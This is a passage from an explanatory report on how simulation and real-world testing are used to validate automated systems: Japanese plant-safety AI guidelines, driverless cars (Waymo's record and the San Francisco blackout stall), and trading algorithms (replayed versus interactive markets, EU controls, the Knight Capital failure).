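IEC 61511 mainly concerns the shutdown system. The owner assesses the hazards and uses four safety integrity levels to specify how reliable each protective function must be. A level 1 function that acts only when needed may fail up to one time in ten, and a level 2 function up to one time in 100. Engineers can use simulation while they develop the system, but they must validate the installed equipment by inspection and testing.

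Japan's economy and health ministries and its national fire agency have issued guidance specifically for machine learning, the Liaison Council of Three Ministries' *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021). Owners assign the AI one of four levels for avoiding risk, and a higher level can require more thorough data and testing. The level drops by one if a separate, conventional mechanism can limit or override the AI's output. If independent safety systems keep the plant safe whatever the AI does, the owner may not need to set a risk requirement for the AI. The guidelines don't allow machine learning to be assigned safety integrity level 2 or higher. If a simple assessment shows that the AI would have to be more dependable than current methods can ensure, the owner must do a full safety assessment or redesign the system, for example by adding independent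 protection.

This approach makes sense because it puts the heaviest demands on equipment that engineers know how to test. But following the guidelines doesn't amount to complying with IEC 61511, and although they require owners to manage the changes that come with an AI system, they don't explain how. The guidelines are also voluntary. The Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *プラント保安分野における AI信頼性評価ガイドラインの改定について* (2021), a notice to local authorities, circulated the revised version as advice.

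The ministries' worked example describes the Yokkaichi controller as planned in March 2021, when it was to suggest settings and an operator would decide whether to use them. By January 2022, it was moving the valves directly. Human involvement affects the level an AI system needs, so the earlier assessment can't simply carry over. Tanoguchi said that Yokogawa had checked the model against the government's guidelines, but the companies' accounts of the live system don't give the level they assigned. Yokogawa's project leader and a senior JSR production manager had also served on the committee that drew up the guidelines, which makes the check less independent. Tanoguchi himself said that the industry still needed third-party guidelines.

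The plant's staff would like to use the controller next on polymerisation, which turns butadiene into rubber, and expect this to be difficult. The guidelines require a separate assessment for each new installation, even if the AI component is the same. Polymerisation gives off heat, so a control error could let the reaction run away. Years of successful distillation provide almost no evidence that the controller would prevent this.

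## Driverless cars in simulated traffic

A driverless car has no safeguard as good as the separate shutdown system at Yokkaichi. Shutting down a distillation column usually makes it safer, but a car that stops in a traffic lane may block an ambulance or be hit by another vehicle. Developers therefore need stronger evidence about the driving software itself, and they can't collect enough of it on the road before release.

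### Why test drives are not enough

In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. In 2016, RAND, an American research institute, used this rate to work out how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were no worse. The answer, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports, was 275 million miles at 95% confidence. This is the 3/n rule with miles in place of simulated runs:

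3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within about 20%, instead of only setting an upper limit on it, would take roughly 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human drivers' rate.

Reported injuries are about 70 times more common than deaths, so testers can measure the injury rate much sooner. But a low injury rate doesn't prove a low death rate, and every major software change makes the miles driven before it less relevant.

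*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of an open-source driving system, Autoware.Universe, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. The system had six of the 14 driving competencies tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. A few thousand miles of driving are enough to reject a system that crashes this often. Simulation is most needed for systems that are already good, because their remaining failures are too rare to find by driving on real roads.

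### How regulators admit simulated evidence

In the European Union, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets the approval rules for fully automated vehicles. A manufacturer may submit simulated results if the approval authority finds its simulation toolchain credible. The toolchain is the set of linked models that make up the simulator, such as those of the vehicle, its sensors, the road and the other traffic. The authority considers five properties:

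- capability: what the toolchain can simulate, and the risks of relying on it
- accuracy: how well its output reproduces measured data
- correctness: how sound its data and algorithms are
- usability: what training its users need and how well the manufacturer manages its use
- fitness for purpose: how well it suits this driving system and the conditions the system will work in

Accuracy corresponds to validation, correctness mostly to verification, and fitness for purpose to intended use. The regulation has no equivalent of the FAA's table of permitted differences between a training simulator and the aircraft, so the manufacturer has to propose and justify its own tolerances. In *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough*, Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues (2026), who include engineers from Renault and Stellantis, call the regulation a useful baseline but "general and qualitative".

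Barbedienne and colleagues worry more about what happens when engineers combine the models. Suppose the camera model detects pedestrians 0.2 seconds too early and the brake model stops the car one metre too soon. Each error might be acceptable alone. At 15 metres per second, however, the early detection takes another three metres off the stopping distance, so the simulated car stops four metres shorter than the real one would. None of the five credibility frameworks that Barbedienne and colleagues reviewed, including the EU's, has a systematic way to work out the credibility of the combined model from that of its parts. Engineers also often lack measurements of the complete system, and assessments rely heavily on what model suppliers report about their own work.

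Simulation is only one part of an EU approval. The authority also requires tests on tracks and public roads, assesses the system's safety design and audits how the manufacturer manages safety. Once the vehicles are in use, the manufacturer must report on their safety.

A comparable UN regulation has passed its main vote but isn't in force. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text, draft Regulation No. 185, on 30 July. It will take effect six months after that notice unless more than a fifth of the countries party to the underlying agreement object, so it can't apply before the end of January 2027.

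The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. Manufacturers must run a safety management system and present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The forum also adopted a companion global technical regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposal, lists virtual, track and real-world tests, a safety case, and monitoring and reporting after release. Draft guidance for both texts includes a framework for judging a simulator's credibility but adds no obligations. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the rules as a beginning but cautioned against treating them as "definitive validation" of the technology.

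### When the recorded follower doesn't brake

A toolchain can reproduce every measured stop correctly and still mislead testers if the surrounding traffic behaves unrealistically. Replay tests have this problem whenever the tested car does something the recorded car didn't.

Suppose a recording shows two cars approaching a crossing at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), the second 20 metres behind the first. A pedestrian is standing near the kerb. The first driver carries on for two seconds before braking, and the second driver brakes one second after that. Testers now replace the first car with a driverless one that notices the pedestrian sooner and immediately slows at 5 metres per second squared. The gap behind it after t seconds is

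20 − 2.5t² metres

which reaches zero after 2.8 seconds. The recorded follower doesn't brake until three seconds have passed, so it hits the tested car at about 50 km/h. A live driver who reacted within one second and braked equally hard would have stopped five metres short. The test has recorded a serious crash because the driverless car was more careful than the human.

Testers can ignore collisions from behind, but then they would miss a driverless car that brakes dangerously hard for no reason. The driver behind matters in live traffic too, where front-to-rear crashes account for 88 of the roughly 180 injury crashes in the safety record of Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company. Waymo's summary doesn't include how often its car was in front.

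Replay can also hide a danger. The recorded pedestrian waited because the first car was still coming. A real pedestrian might see the driverless car brake early and start to cross, but the recorded one stays on the kerb, so the test doesn't show how the car would have responded.

### Traffic that reacts

Learned road users are meant to solve this. Developers train a neural network on recorded traffic to predict how each driver, cyclist or pedestrian will probably move next, given the map and everyone's recent movements. The simulator uses those probabilities to pick a movement for each road user, advances them all by a fraction of a second, and repeats. The encounter models used for aircraft also generate traffic from probabilities, but here the road users respond to what the tested car has just done.

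Since 2023, Waymo has run a public competition, the Sim Agents Challenge, for models of this kind. Each model receives about one second of a recorded scene and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. For features such as speed, acceleration, distance to other road users, collisions and leaving the road, the scoring program separately estimates from the 32 versions how probable the real outcome was. It then combines the results into one realism score. A model scores lower if, for example, the real car slowed sharply but did not do so in any of the 32 versions.

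The score rewards ordinary driving, but safety testers mostly care about the exceptions. In an eight-second scene, a car going 30 miles per hour covers about 0.07 miles. If human drivers crash once in 330,000 miles, only about one scene in five million contains a crash, so a model's score barely drops if its simulated drivers never make a dangerous mistake. The recorded continuation also can't show how people would treat a driverless car that waits longer or always gives way, because it shows only how they responded to the car that was actually there.

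Changing the traffic can change the verdict on the tested car, as it did in the simulations by Peng and colleagues. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared planners in three kinds of test, each scored out of 100:

| What controlled the car | Match with the human's path (car doesn't move) | Driving among recorded vehicles | Driving among rule-following vehicles |
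|---|---|---|---|
| The human driver's recorded path | 100 | 94 | 80 |
| A planner trained to imitate that path | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| A planner that simulates several options and picks the best | 42 | 93 | 92 |

A developer who looked only at the match with the human's path would have picked the imitator, which drove badly. The top row shows that reactive tests can also mislead. The same human driving lost 14 points because its path fitted the original traffic, not the simulated traffic that replaced it. The planner in the last row had an advantage among the rule-following vehicles because it plans its own driving with the same kind of car-following rule, which real drivers follow less neatly.

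It is probably best to test a car both in replayed traffic and among simulated vehicles that react to it. If the car fails only in replay, engineers can check whether it failed because the recorded vehicles did not move out of its way. If it fails only among reactive vehicles, they can check whether a real driver would have done what the simulated one did.

### Using simulated results to save real tests

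*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, observes that a simulator's fidelity and assumptions limit what it can show, while physical tests are limited in coverage, exposure and duration. Engineers can partly offset both weaknesses by running the same scenes on the track and in the simulator.

Suppose they want the average gap a car leaves when it stops for a pedestrian. They pick 20 scenes at random and stage each one on a track, where the gap averages 2.0 metres. The simulator gives 2.3 metres for the same 20 scenes and 2.6 metres for 10,000 others drawn from the same mix. So the 20 scenes were harder than usual, by 0.3 metres according to the simulator. Adding that difference to the track result gives an estimate of

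2.0 + (2.6 − 2.3) = 2.3 metres

The simulator's results are 0.3 metres too favourable on the paired scenes. Because the engineers use the simulator only to judge how typical the track scenes were, this error cancels out if it is about the same in every scene.

How much this helps depends on r, the correlation between the paired results. Engineers can multiply the simulated difference by a weight, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. With n paired tests and N further simulated runs, the variance of the estimate is then the variance from the track tests alone multiplied by

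1 − r² × N/(N + n)

With more simulation, N/(N + n) approaches 1 and the factor approaches 1 − r². For r = 0.9, this limit is 0.19, so 19 paired tests are as precise as 100 track tests without a simulator. For r = 0.5, the limit is 0.75, which saves only a quarter of the track tests. Once N is large, more simulation barely helps, and the engineers need a better simulator or more real tests to improve precision.

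The engineers still need some real tests, because they estimate both r and the simulator's average error from pairs of real and simulated tests. The correlation can also be high for ordinary stops and low on ice. The method does little for very rare outcomes. If none of the 20 track tests ends in a crash, the engineers can't estimate how well simulated crashes correlate with real ones, so they can use fewer real tests to estimate stopping distances and near misses, but not deaths.

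### Waymo's record on the road

Waymo has more live evidence than its rivals. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in five metropolitan areas. The company compares its crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers on similar roads:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
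| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The serious-injury figures imply that Waymo's cars had about three serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had 58, a gap far too large to be chance. Waymo adjusts the human benchmark for the districts where its cars drive most, leaves out freeways, and raises the human count of minor injuries because many go unreported. It doesn't correct the serious-injury count for under-reporting, and this omission, if anything, favours the human drivers.

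The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the insurers' research body, published an independent study of 50 million miles driven between 2021 and 2024. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo's robotaxis had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, although their crash rate in Austin was 4% higher. The institute's president, David Harkey, has warned that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

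Waymo's mileage is almost exactly RAND's 275 million, but it doesn't pass RAND's test. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell and died when another car hit him, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, an Arizona newspaper report. With one death, the 3 in the 3/n rule becomes about 4.7, which puts the upper bound at 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles. That is above the human 1.09, even if Waymo bears no blame for the crash. (The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets, because it includes rural roads and freeways.)

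The record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people where they operate. It is weaker evidence for simulation, because Waymo also relied on road testing and a gradual expansion, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed. The figures count only crashes, so they don't include incidents such as a car blocking an ambulance for half an hour.

### The San Francisco power cut

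On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

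At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above the usual volume. Replies slowed, and some cars waited at already congested junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and after over 96% of them the car drove on by itself. Crews had to retrieve just over 60 cars. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, but KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), a report on a city hearing, describes them as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, counting stops as cars.

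The city's account is in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed jointly with the fire, police and emergency departments. It lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Firefighters arriving at the burning substation had to move another Waymo out of the way. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold.

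Waymo knows of two cars that first responders moved, while the city counts at least four incidents of this. The city also acknowledges that it can't fully separate the harm the cars did from the harm the power cut would have done anyway.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Most of the cars seem to have stopped, sent a request and waited for a reply, as Waymo designed them to. The trouble came from the number of requests sent at once.

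This can happen suddenly, as an invented example shows. Suppose ten remote workers each need a minute per request, so together they can answer ten a minute. At eight requests a minute, cars rarely wait long. At twelve, with the same software in the cars, the backlog grows by two every minute. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting and each new request takes 12 minutes to reach a worker.

A simulation of one Waymo at one dark junction, with a remote worker who always answers promptly, would have missed this. Running it 10,000 times wouldn't have helped, because cars that share a queue for remote help don't fail independently. The stalled cars also made things worse by getting in each other's way. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed to images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and noted that such a jam may be difficult to clear if remote assistance treats each car separately.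 Each blocked car may then generate another request.

Waymo says the confirmation requests had worked during smaller outages. But a queue that clears easily with a few dozen cars may not clear with hundreds, just as results from a small reactor test rig may not hold at full scale. There had also been a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers handling an emergency made five calls to Waymo's hotline, lasting 38 minutes in all, without getting an effective response.

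A useful simulation would have needed hundreds of Waymos, a limited number of remote workers, dark traffic signals across a whole district and a hotline that could get overloaded. Human drivers' behavior in a blackout is hard to predict, but the queue for remote workers is much easier to model, and Waymo could have validated that part against request times from the smaller outages. San Francisco wants regulators to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with the fleet and to test them with city agencies in tabletop and on-road exercises. These exercises would also test the phone calls and decisions that are hardest to simulate.

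Waymo now has an alarm for sudden surges in requests. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that it can also tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so that cars at dark signals don't need to ask for help. This should make the queue much shorter, but it also removes a human check from many cars at once. If the software misjudges a certain kind of dark junction, hundreds of cars could repeat the mistake in one evening, so the new instruction also needs testing at the scale of the fleet.

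The fleet is also growing. Waymo said at the hearing in March 2026 that it employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, according to KQED. By September it had nearly 4,000 cars. If it hasn't added operators in proportion, the results of a queue test from March no longer apply to the service, even if the driving software hasn't changed.

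## Trading algorithms in replayed and responsive markets

A trading algorithm chooses what to buy or sell, when and at what price, and sends its orders to an exchange without a person approving each one. Some algorithms try to profit from price changes. Others carry out a trade that somebody has already decided on, such as a pension fund's sale of a large shareholding, at the lowest cost they can. In both cases, the algorithm's own orders change the prices it gets, and a test on recorded prices leaves out this effect.

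### What it costs to buy 500 shares

Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019), in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, give a small example of an order book, the list of orders that an exchange has received but not yet filled:

| Shares buyers want | Buyers' price | Sellers' price | Shares for sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | $585.33 | $585.94 | 200 |
| 18 | $585.32 | $585.98 | 200 |
| 150 | $585.10 | $586.10 | 200 |
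| 5 | $585.05 | $586.89 | 300 |
| 300 | $585.01 | $586.95 | 50 |

The midpoint between the best buying price and the best selling price is $585.635. Suppose an algorithm orders 500 shares at whatever price is available. The exchange fills the order from the cheapest offers upwards, so the average price is

(200 × 585.94 + 200 × 585.98 + 100 × 586.10) ÷ 500 = $585.988

The simplest tests fill every order at the midpoint or at the last traded price. A midpoint test would understate the cost of this purchase by 500 shares × $0.353, or $176.50. A test that used the lowest asking price would still understate it by $24, because only 200 shares were for sale at that price.

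Because of these costs, a strategy that breaks even in the test can lose money in the market. For example, if the algorithm buys 491 shares and immediately sells them to the listed buyers, a midpoint test shows no gain or loss, but in this order book the algorithm would lose about $454.

The calculation also assumes that other traders don't react. Suppose the algorithm buys 200 shares first, and the remaining sellers notice the demand and raise their prices by 10 cents before it buys the other 300. The purchase then costs $30 more. A program can use a recorded order book to calculate the cost of using up the listed offers, but the recording doesn't show how the sellers would have reacted, because they never saw the algorithm's order.

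Some tests estimate market response with a formula. A common one, the square-root law, puts the cost per share at roughly

spread cost + c × daily volatility × √(order size ÷ daily trading volume)

where c is a constant fitted to past trades. If c is 1 and the price typically moves 2% a day, an order for 1% of the day's volume costs about 0.2% on top of the spread. An order four times as large costs about 0.4%. As Balch and colleagues point out, the formula ignores how the algorithm splits the order up and how fast it trades. A firm testing an algorithm that carries out large orders usually wants to know exactly that.

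### Replaying an hour of orders

Balch and colleagues compared two more realistic tests by placing large orders in a replayed market and in one made up of simulated traders. They ran both on ABIDES, an open-source market simulator that Byrd, Hybinette and Balch introduced in *ABIDES* (2019).

The replay used an hour of recorded Nasdaq orders, from 9:30 to 10:30 a.m. Traders placed 41,554 new limit orders, about one every 87 milliseconds, and made 38,791 full or partial cancellations. The simulator rebuilt the opening order book and submitted each recorded order at its original time. In each run, an experimental agent added one order, and the team compared the midpoint with its path in a replay without that order.

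The team began with orders for twice as many shares as the best offer or bid contained. They placed 100 buy orders and 100 sell orders, each in a separate run, with the order times spaced five seconds apart between 9:45 and 9:53. The midpoint jumped and then moved back towards its recorded path. It returned faster after sell orders, and after buy orders it hadn't settled within a minute.

They then tried orders for 50%, 200%, 300% and 1,000% of the best quote, with 20 buys and 20 sells at each size. Larger orders moved the price further, and the price took longer to recover. Orders for 50% moved it slightly in the wrong direction, so that buying lowered the price. Balch and colleagues report this but don't explain it. All 360 runs covered the same eight minutes of one morning, so they are far from independent.

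The price recovers largely because the replay keeps submitting everyone else's orders at the prices their senders chose in the original market, which rebuilds the order book around the recorded price. Recorded trades create another distortion, because the replay treats each one as a cancellation of the order it filled. Suppose the experimental agent buys the 200 shares at $585.94 that a recorded buyer took two seconds later. In a real market, that buyer would now have to pay $585.98 or wait. In the replay, there is no order left to cancel, so the buyer's demand has no effect on the price.

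Replay, which traders call backtesting, is nevertheless by far the most common way to test a trading strategy, according to Balch and colleagues. They warn that an algorithm trained in a replayed market may learn to exploit price patterns that wouldn't exist if the market responded. For example, it could learn that prices soon recover after a large purchase and begin to buy too aggressively. (Replayed conversations have the same weakness as a test of a chatbot, because the recorded user can't answer what the new model writes.)

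### Simulated traders that respond

For the interactive simulation, Balch and colleagues replaced the recording with 100 "zero-intelligence" traders, very simple programs that economists have used since the 1990s to study how much of a market's behaviour comes from its rules rather than from clever participants. Each trader arrived at random times, received a noisy estimate of the share's value and randomly decided whether to buy or sell. It then set a price that would give it a particular profit, though it might accept a smaller profit to trade at once.

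After 200 of the simulation's 1,000 time steps, the experimental agent bought or sold everything available within 1% of the best price. The team ran each simulation twice with the same random numbers, once with this order and once without it, and measured the difference in the midpoint. They did this 100 times and also tried orders for other fractions of the available shares.

| | Replayed market | Interactive market |
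|---|---|---|
| Other traders | Recorded orders | 100 simulated traders |
| Size of the added order | 50% to 1,000% of the best quote | In the main test, everything within 1% of the best price |
| Price afterwards | Moved back towards its recorded path | Settled at a new level |

Balch and colleagues give three reasons why the price didn't return. First, the large order had used up the offers near the midpoint, so later orders that would have traded immediately had to wait in the book. This effect was brief because each trader cancelled its old orders whenever it came back to the market. Second, the traders' holdings had changed, which altered how much they would pay for another share. Third, some traders accepted the current price in exchange for an immediate trade, so a change in that price changed what they did next.

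The two results are hard to compare directly because the orders were sized differently. In the example order book, an order for 200% of the best offer would be 400 shares, while an order for everything within 1% of the best price would be 950. But the price settled at a new level in one market and drifted back in the other. That difference matters to anyone buying in stages, because waiting between purchases saves money if the price recovers within a minute or two, but saves much less if the price has moved permanently.

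Balch and colleagues say researchers usually think a large order causes a shock that gradually fades, perhaps not completely. They think the interactive result fits existing models better, but they don't conclude that interactive simulation is the better test. Their main objection is that nobody knows whether the simulated market is realistic.

These simulated traders may even have produced a plausible result for the wrong reason. When a real trader sees a very large purchase, she may suspect that the buyer knows something and raise her estimate of the share's value. The zero-intelligence traders didn't do this, because their estimates came from a random process that the order couldn't affect. They also can't learn to anticipate the algorithm, as real rivals may.

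### Checking a simulated market against a real one

Nobody can observe the same market both with and without a large order, so placing one in a real market can't directly show what difference it made. Byrd and colleagues give the example of buying a million IBM shares in New York at 10 a.m. on 22 October 2018 and also not buying them.

A simulator can run the same market with and without a particular order. ABIDES gives each simulated trader its own stream of random numbers, so an extra order from one trader doesn't alter the random numbers the others receive, and any difference in their behavior comes from changes in the market. Comparing the two runs measures the order's effect in the simulated market very precisely, but it doesn't make that market more realistic.

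Modellers therefore usually check whether the simulated prices share certain statistical regularities with real ones. Vié and Farmer (2023), in *Towards Evology*, did so for a model of the US stock market in which index funds, actively managed funds and private investors trade 21 stocks. A user can add a fund that follows a new strategy and watch how it does as the others keep trading. Three of the checks were:

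| Regularity in real markets | Result in the model |
|---|---|
| Extreme daily price changes are more common than a bell curve predicts | Excess kurtosis, a measure of extreme values, was 1.3 (0 for a bell curve) |
| Trading volume rises with volatility | Correlation of 0.48 |
| Volatility rises when prices fall | Correlation of −0.005 |

Vié and Farmer count the last result as a match because it is negative, although it is practically zero. They also acknowledge that share prices in the model were far too high, in the thousands of dollars, and depended strongly on the random behaviour of the private investors. So a model can pass a list of such checks and still get something as basic as the price level wrong.

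A simulator could score perfectly on these checks and still be wrong about how prices respond to one new participant, because the regularities describe only how prices behave in general. A firm testing an algorithm needs to know that response, so it needs to validate the simulator against measurements of real responses.

A firm could measure how its algorithm's orders affect the price by randomising its own small trades. Each time the algorithm wants to trade, it randomly either sends the order now or waits, and the firm compares the average price movement after sending with the average after waiting. The difference estimates the average effect of an order, though not the effect of any single one. Suppose an order moves the price by one cent, while other trading typically moves it about ten cents up or down over the same minute. Measuring the effect to within half a cent would take roughly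 3,000 moments with an order and 3,000 without. The firm could then check whether its simulator predicts the same effect. The result would apply only to small orders in similar conditions, and few firms would randomise an order large enough to move the market.

### What EU law requires besides the test

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires algorithmic trading firms to test a new or substantially changed algorithm before using it. The firm must check that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it keeps working when the market is under stress. The firm must run these tests in an environment separate from the one it trades in, and it remains responsible for them even if an exchange or a software company supplies the testing environment.

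The firm must also carry out conformance testing, which checks that the algorithm reads the exchange's data properly and interacts as intended with the system that matches buyers and sellers. An algorithm can pass this test even if it should not have sent the orders, as long as they are valid. Once a year, the firm must stress-test its systems with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. These tests show whether the computers can handle the load, but they don't show how other traders would behave in a crisis.

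The regulation sets no standard for how closely the test environment must resemble the market, and it doesn't require the other traders in the test to react. It is much more specific about what must limit the damage if the test was wrong. The European Commission requires firms to have these protections, among others:

| Stage | Protection |
|---|---|
| Before release | Preset limits on the number of financial instruments and exchanges, on the price, value and number of orders, and on the positions the algorithm may build up |
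| Before each order goes out | Automatic blocks on orders that are too large or outside a set price range, and on excessive numbers of messages |
| During trading | Monitoring with alerts within five seconds, and an automatic stop after a strategy has run a set number of times, until a person switches it back on |
| In an emergency | The ability to cancel every unfilled order immediately |
| After trading | Comparison of the firm's own records with those of exchanges and brokers |

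The limits set before release apply even if the algorithm has already worked well on another exchange. Most of these protections would be unnecessary if passing the tests were enough to show that an algorithm is safe. The regulation therefore requires a form of staged release, but it doesn't set the size of the limits or specify how much successful live trading justifies raising them.

The UK kept these rules after leaving the EU. The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), by the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), examined how ten firms that trade with their own money apply them. Some tested their algorithms on invented scenarios, some on recordings of past market stress and some on both. The best firms quickly added new episodes of stress to their tests. Some firms' simulations lacked sophistication or didn't seem to cover a wide range of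 market conditions. Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the supplier's tests.

The FCA was more satisfied with what happened after testing. All ten firms had adequate automatic controls on outgoing orders, and they released algorithms slowly, starting with small pilot trades that staff examined closely. Pilot trades are useful because the other traders are real. But even if 100 pilot trades go well, the fault rate could still be as high as 3% under the 3/n rule, and small orders show little about how the market would respond to large ones.

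The review also found that some firms concentrated on whether an algorithm worked and left most of the checking for misconduct until after it had traded. A simple simulated market would probably not help them much. Spoofing, for example, means placing orders without intending to fill them, to mislead others about demand. Simulated traders that ignore everyone else's orders can't be misled, so an algorithm that had learned to spoof might look harmless among them.

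The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) reports that the FCA obtained attestations (formal assurances that a firm is meeting its obligations) from two firms after the review.

### Knight Capital's eighth server

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because one of its servers was running the wrong software. This is the best-known failure of an automated trading system, and it had little to do with how realistic a simulated market was. The main account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

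Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme that opened on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. To activate the new function, the programmers reused the order marker, or flag, that had once activated Power Peg.

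Power Peg originally counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function to another part of SMARS and didn't retest Power Peg, so nobody noticed that it would no longer stop once an order was complete.

Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody noticed. Knight did not require a second person to check the installation.

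When the market opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold:

| | |
|---|---|
| Customer orders that set off the fault | 212 |
| Resulting trades | More than 4 million |
| Shares traded | More than 397 million, in 154 stocks |
| Duration | About 45 minutes |
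| Unwanted purchases | About $3.5 billion, in 80 stocks |
| Unwanted sales of shares Knight didn't own | About $3.15 billion, in 74 stocks |

The new code worked, so it would have passed even a perfect simulated test, but that pass would have been evidence only about servers with the new code installed. On 1 August, Knight was running seven such servers and an eighth with old code, a broken counter and a flag that had since been repurposed. Nobody at Knight knew about this combination. Test evidence applies only to the configuration tested, so somebody has to check that the same configuration is running live. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the disaster.

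Installing the code in stages didn't help either, because the exchange's programme didn't open until 1 August, so Knight couldn't see beforehand how the new function would handle live orders. A staged release is useful only if each stage exercises the new behaviour and somebody checks the results before the next one starts.

From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30.

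Knight's engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it. This made things worse, because orders were still arriving with the reused flag and those seven servers started running Power Peg too. An earlier version's record shows only that it worked with the inputs of its time, so a firm that plans to fall back on one needs to test it with the inputs it would receive today.

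An automatic limit on Knight's total position could have stopped the losses without anyone having to understand the fault. The account collecting the unwanted trades had a $2 million position limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to any system that could block orders. If the final position of about $6.65 billion had built up at a steady rate, it would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Like the shutdown system on the distillation column at Yokkaichi, such a limit works whatever the fault.

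Limits on order size would have been much less useful, because the average trade was only about 100 shares. But together, the trades were large enough to move the market. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of all trading.

A US rule in force since 2011 required brokers such as Knight to have automatic controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits. Knight's staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they complied, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight had a smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million on the Monday. The firm fixed that system but didn't check whether others could send mistaken orders. Knight paid a $12 million penalty for the 2012 failure, in the first case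 brought under the rule, according to the SEC (2013).

### When a changed algorithm needs a new test

EU supervisors now expect firms to guard against the kind of loop that caused Knight's losses. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), states that firms splitting a large order into smaller ones should limit the size of each small order and check that the small orders don't add up to more than the original. At Knight, one part of the system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS.

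The briefing followed an EU-wide inspection of such controls, which regulators began after a sudden market crash in the Nordic countries in 2022. The regulators found that most firms had controls on outgoing orders but set them up in different ways, and not always robustly. The guidance isn't binding (ESMA, 2026).

ESMA also lists changes that should lead a firm to consider retesting, including new rules for choosing the price, timing or size of orders, a move to another exchange or type of asset, a new data supplier, different risk limits, and retraining an algorithm that uses machine learning. Several of these don't alter the trading code. By this standard, Knight's reuse of an old flag would be a reason to retest everything that could still read it.

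Gradual change is harder to catch. ESMA warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose a firm retrains its algorithm every week and each update raises the average order size by 2%. Each update looks minor, but after a year the orders are 2.8 times as large (1.02⁵²), and the market may respond to them differently. The NRC addresses a similar problem in reactor calculations by requiring owners to add up the effects of successive changes. A trading firm could do the same by comparing each new version with the last fully tested version as well as with last week's.

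## Pricing and purchasing agents among other agents

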